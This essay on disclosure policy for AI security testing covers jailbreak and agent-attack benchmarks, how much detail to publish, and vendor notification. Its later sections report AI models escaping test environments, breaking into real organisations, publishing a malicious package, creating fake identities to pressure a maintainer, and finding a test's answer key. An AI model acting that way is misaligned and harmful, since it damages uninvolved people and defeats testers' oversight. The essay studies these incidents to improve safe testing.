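Heldt and colleagues call their test environments ENV-A, ENV-B and so on. They also replace the type of weakness with labels such as "Group 1", because knowing the type would narrow an attacker's search. These labels are needed for security only until the software is safe, and a product whose only fault is inventing refunds does not need them.

Heldt and colleagues released anonymised outcomes and the scripts that turn them into the paper's tables, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Other researchers can request controlled access to the private environments, and the team promises to help them reproduce the full study, subject to the disclosure process and safeguards. The team also wants to keep the solutions out of future models' training data.

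Shaw finds serious mistakes in an earlier benchmark for attacks on agents but does not name it, an omission unrelated to security. Of the benchmark's 43 attack texts, 39 never reached the agent, yet all were counted as attempted attacks. The benchmark's reported success rate for attacks on one small model was 62.8%, but none succeeded in Shaw's corrected test.

Shaw's stated aim is "to correct the scientific record", but the paper doesn't name the benchmark. A reader who relies on the benchmark's figures therefore can't tell from the paper that they are wrong. Nobody can use a scoring mistake to attack anyone, so Shaw could have named the benchmark and given its creators a chance to reply.

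### Notice to several companies at once

An agent often combines one company's model with another's browser and a third's security filter. When the agent fails, each company involved may be able to prevent some of the harm. The model's developer can retrain it, the agent's vendor can change its instructions or require approval for risky actions, and the filter's maker can update what it blocks. Each can also argue that another company is responsible. Shaw points out that a team building on someone else's hosted model can't change the model and can only limit what the agent may do.

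*Voluntary Servitude* reports notifying every provider, which would be about eleven companies if "providers" means the developers of the models. Sending each of them the defence was a good idea, although the defence is most useful to agent vendors, who can add it to their products directly.

Notifying eleven companies instead of one makes it much less likely that every company will be ready in time. If each has a 90% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days, independently of the rest, the chance that all eleven do is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. If any company misses the deadline, the researchers have to either keep waiting or publish while some customers are unprotected.

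Notifying vendors on different dates can leave some with less time to fix a shared flaw. Suppose a group tells one vendor on 1 June and another on 1 July that the same planted text works on both their agents. If the group releases the text when the first vendor's 90 days end, the second vendor will have had only 60 days. The group should send all the notices on one day and set one release date. It could then allow a single extension for vendors that show they are close to a fix.

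It is also easier to tell whether a date has passed than whether a flaw has been fixed. Heldt and colleagues tested software while AI agents were repairing it. In 92 of 524 test periods, the original exploit no longer worked but another one did. A vendor's statement that the reported attack no longer works is therefore weak evidence of a repair. The figure is not the failure rate of vendors' patches, because some of the 92 were half-finished repairs and many came from the same sessions. Similarly, the defence from *Voluntary Servitude* stopped most of the attacks in tests, but the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

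Agent evaluations are harder to publish in full because the log of an agent's commands during a successful break-in is a set of instructions for repeating it. Zhang et al. and Heldt et al. both withheld their logs for this reason. Buyers can still use the success counts, but other researchers can't check whether each success was real without private access to the logs.

### How MLCommons decides how much detail to publish

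*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has the most explicit policy on detail. It measures how well eight chatbot models keep to their safety rules when a user tries to get around them. The October benchmark has 264 harmful requests in eleven categories. The researchers gave the models each request plainly, then in versions rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap.

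MLCommons names all eight models: Gemma 3N E4B and Gemma 4 31B from Google, LFM2-24B-A2B from Liquid AI, Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, and MiniMax M2.7. It publishes less as the results become more specific.

| Material | Does MLCommons publish it? |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and Resilience Gap | Yes, with the model's name |
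| Results for each hazard, such as violent crime | Yes, pooled across all models |
| Results for each category of attack | Yes, pooled across all models |
| One model's results for one hazard or attack category | No |
| Rewritten prompts, names of specific attacks, code | No, authorised reviewers only |
| Scoring rules and the automatic judge's error rates | Yes |
| The judge's component models and prompts | No, authorised reviewers only |

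Buyers can see which models resist jailbreaks better overall, without attackers being able to look up which technique works best on each model. MLCommons keeps the full records for auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code.

MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. It also asked whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials, and how skilled they are likely to be.

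This approach can lead to publication as well as secrecy. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more specific than pooled results, since specialised knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. Child sexual exploitation received equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons plans to publish those in future versions. The two cases differ because an identifiable group of people could use named results on child sexual exploitation to protect others.

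Accuracy is the other reason for withholding results. A member organisation proposed that MLCommons should publish a model's result for a sensitive hazard only with a margin of error, and MLCommons adopted this rule for every hazard. The current benchmark can't meet the rule because it has only 24 plain requests per hazard. If a model answers two of them unsafely, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers runs from about 2% to 26%.

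That interval doesn't account for errors by the automatic judge, which wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in the set used to check it. At the same error rate, it would have counted at least 37.9% of all benchmark answers as unsafe, but it counted only 18.65% as unsafe under attack. The judge must therefore have performed differently on the two sets, so nobody can use its published error rates to correct the benchmark results.

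Pooling also hides less about individual models when a result is close to zero. The unsafe rate for plain requests about violent crime was 1.56%, or 3 of 192 answers, so at least five of the eight models answered all 24 requests safely. Revealing this does no harm, but a result close to 100% would reveal weaknesses in most of the models.

The developers had 14 days' notice. Under MLCommons' existing opt-out policy, they could refuse publication only if their licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Fourteen days is enough to question a result but probably not to retrain a model. All eight models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a developer can't repair the copies already in use. The notice is therefore more a courtesy than an embargo meant to give developers time for repairs.

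MLCommons left out closed commercial models partly because their terms might forbid this kind of test. That made it easier to name every system, but the policy has not yet been tried with a vendor that could refuse. MLCommons also showed preliminary results to its working group and outside experts before publication. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and two of the models are Google's, so MLCommons should say whether every developer saw the same material at the same time.

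A group evaluating agents could follow the same policy but would have to decide which failures the policy covers. Suppose the group tests Agent B and two rivals, publishes each product's overall failure rate, and pools all other results across the three. A shop could not tell whether Agent B tends to invent refunds or to forward customer records. The group should pool only the failures that an attacker could exploit. It can list the others, such as invented refunds and wrong dates, separately for each named product.

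### Tests that reached real organisations

These policies concern vendors, users and attackers, because the researchers expect the test itself to harm nobody. In the summer of 2026, that expectation proved wrong in several cybersecurity evaluations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta then confirmed an incident of its own, according to Robinson (2026), who compared the cases for legal and security professionals. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents in one of the UK institute's tests had targeted real people and organisations.

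| | Anthropic's tests | Meta's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 named, a third described only as an internal research model | Muse Spark 1.1 named | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named |
| Tester | Irregular named | Irregular named | AISI itself |
| Affected organisation | Three, unnamed | One, unnamed | Described as an open-source software project |
| First notice | Late July, for incidents going back to April | No full report from Meta | Authorities told on the day of detection |
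| Public disclosure | 30 July | Early August | 4 August |

Anthropic was slow to find the incidents but acted quickly once it looked. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the earliest took place in April. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following week. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

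AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the agents' activity began, and contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre later that day. AISI published its account a week later. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and attributed 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI says the attempts failed and it knows of no resulting harm.

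AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access. Anthropic's test was supposed to be offline, and the models were told so in their instructions, but someone had misconfigured the test machines. Robinson also describes a milder case, in which the testing company Frontier Security blocked most of the web but left open GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model Kimi K3 used it to find the test's answer key.

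Researchers who describe a test as offline should explain how they checked that it was. Looking through a few logs isn't enough. Anthropic found outside access in only six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. It is more reliable to block all outgoing connections by default and set off an alarm whenever an agent attempts one.

Testers also can't depend on the agent to notice that something is wrong. In a September follow-up, Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation for two newer models. They took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is uncertain how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

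Naming the tester was useful because several AI companies had hired it. Irregular ran the test environments in Anthropic's and Meta's cases and in a separate OpenAI incident. Its spokesperson said Meta's incident came from the same problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If Anthropic had written only "a testing partner", Irregular's other clients would have had less reason to check their own logs. OpenAI's disclosure had already helped to uncover other incidents by prompting Anthropic's review.

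### What testers owe the organisations they reach

Testers who harm an outside organisation have a duty to tell it, separate from any duty to notify the AI vendor. A 90-day embargo agreed with the vendor gives it time to repair its product before publication, but must not delay notice to an organisation whose systems an agent has entered. That organisation needs to know immediately because it may have to change passwords, look for altered files or warn its own customers.

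The tester may be the only one who can notify an affected organisation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Robinson points out that the evidence of such an incident may sit in logs that nobody reviews or keeps for long. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days cannot reconstruct an intrusion in April if it is first warned in July. The tester should therefore preserve its own records and give the organisation the parts that concern it.

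Logs of test runs that reach real systems need more protection than ordinary test logs. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one Claude model accessed a production database, one that a business was using. A log of that run could contain information about people unconnected with the test. The tester should keep it out of any public release, even if the researchers had promised to publish all raw outputs.

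The people affected by an incident need a warning even if the authorities have already had one. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents in AISI's test created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project. The maintainer needs to know which accounts were fake to decide which other messages and contributions to distrust. A briefing to the National Cyber Security Centre helps the maintainer only if someone passes on the details.

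Affected organisations also have a better claim to anonymity than AI vendors. They didn't offer a product for testing, and publicity about the intrusion could attract other attackers. They should normally decide whether the tester names them, although the law may require them to inform customers. An AI company can name its model and the tester without naming the affected organisations, as Anthropic did.

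An organisation that the tester can't reach may not realise that a report which doesn't name it is about its own systems. Anthropic took this risk when it published its account while still trying to contact the third organisation. Waiting for a reply would have delayed a warning that was useful to other AI companies, so publishing was reasonable. A tester in that position can ask a national cybersecurity agency or a coordinator such as CERT/CC to help find someone at the organisation who will respond.

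Some of the people affected can't be contacted individually. For example, CRN reports that a Claude model published a malicious Python package, and anyone who downloaded it could be at risk. They can check their computers only if they know what to look for, so in a case like this the tester should have the package removed and then publish its name immediately.
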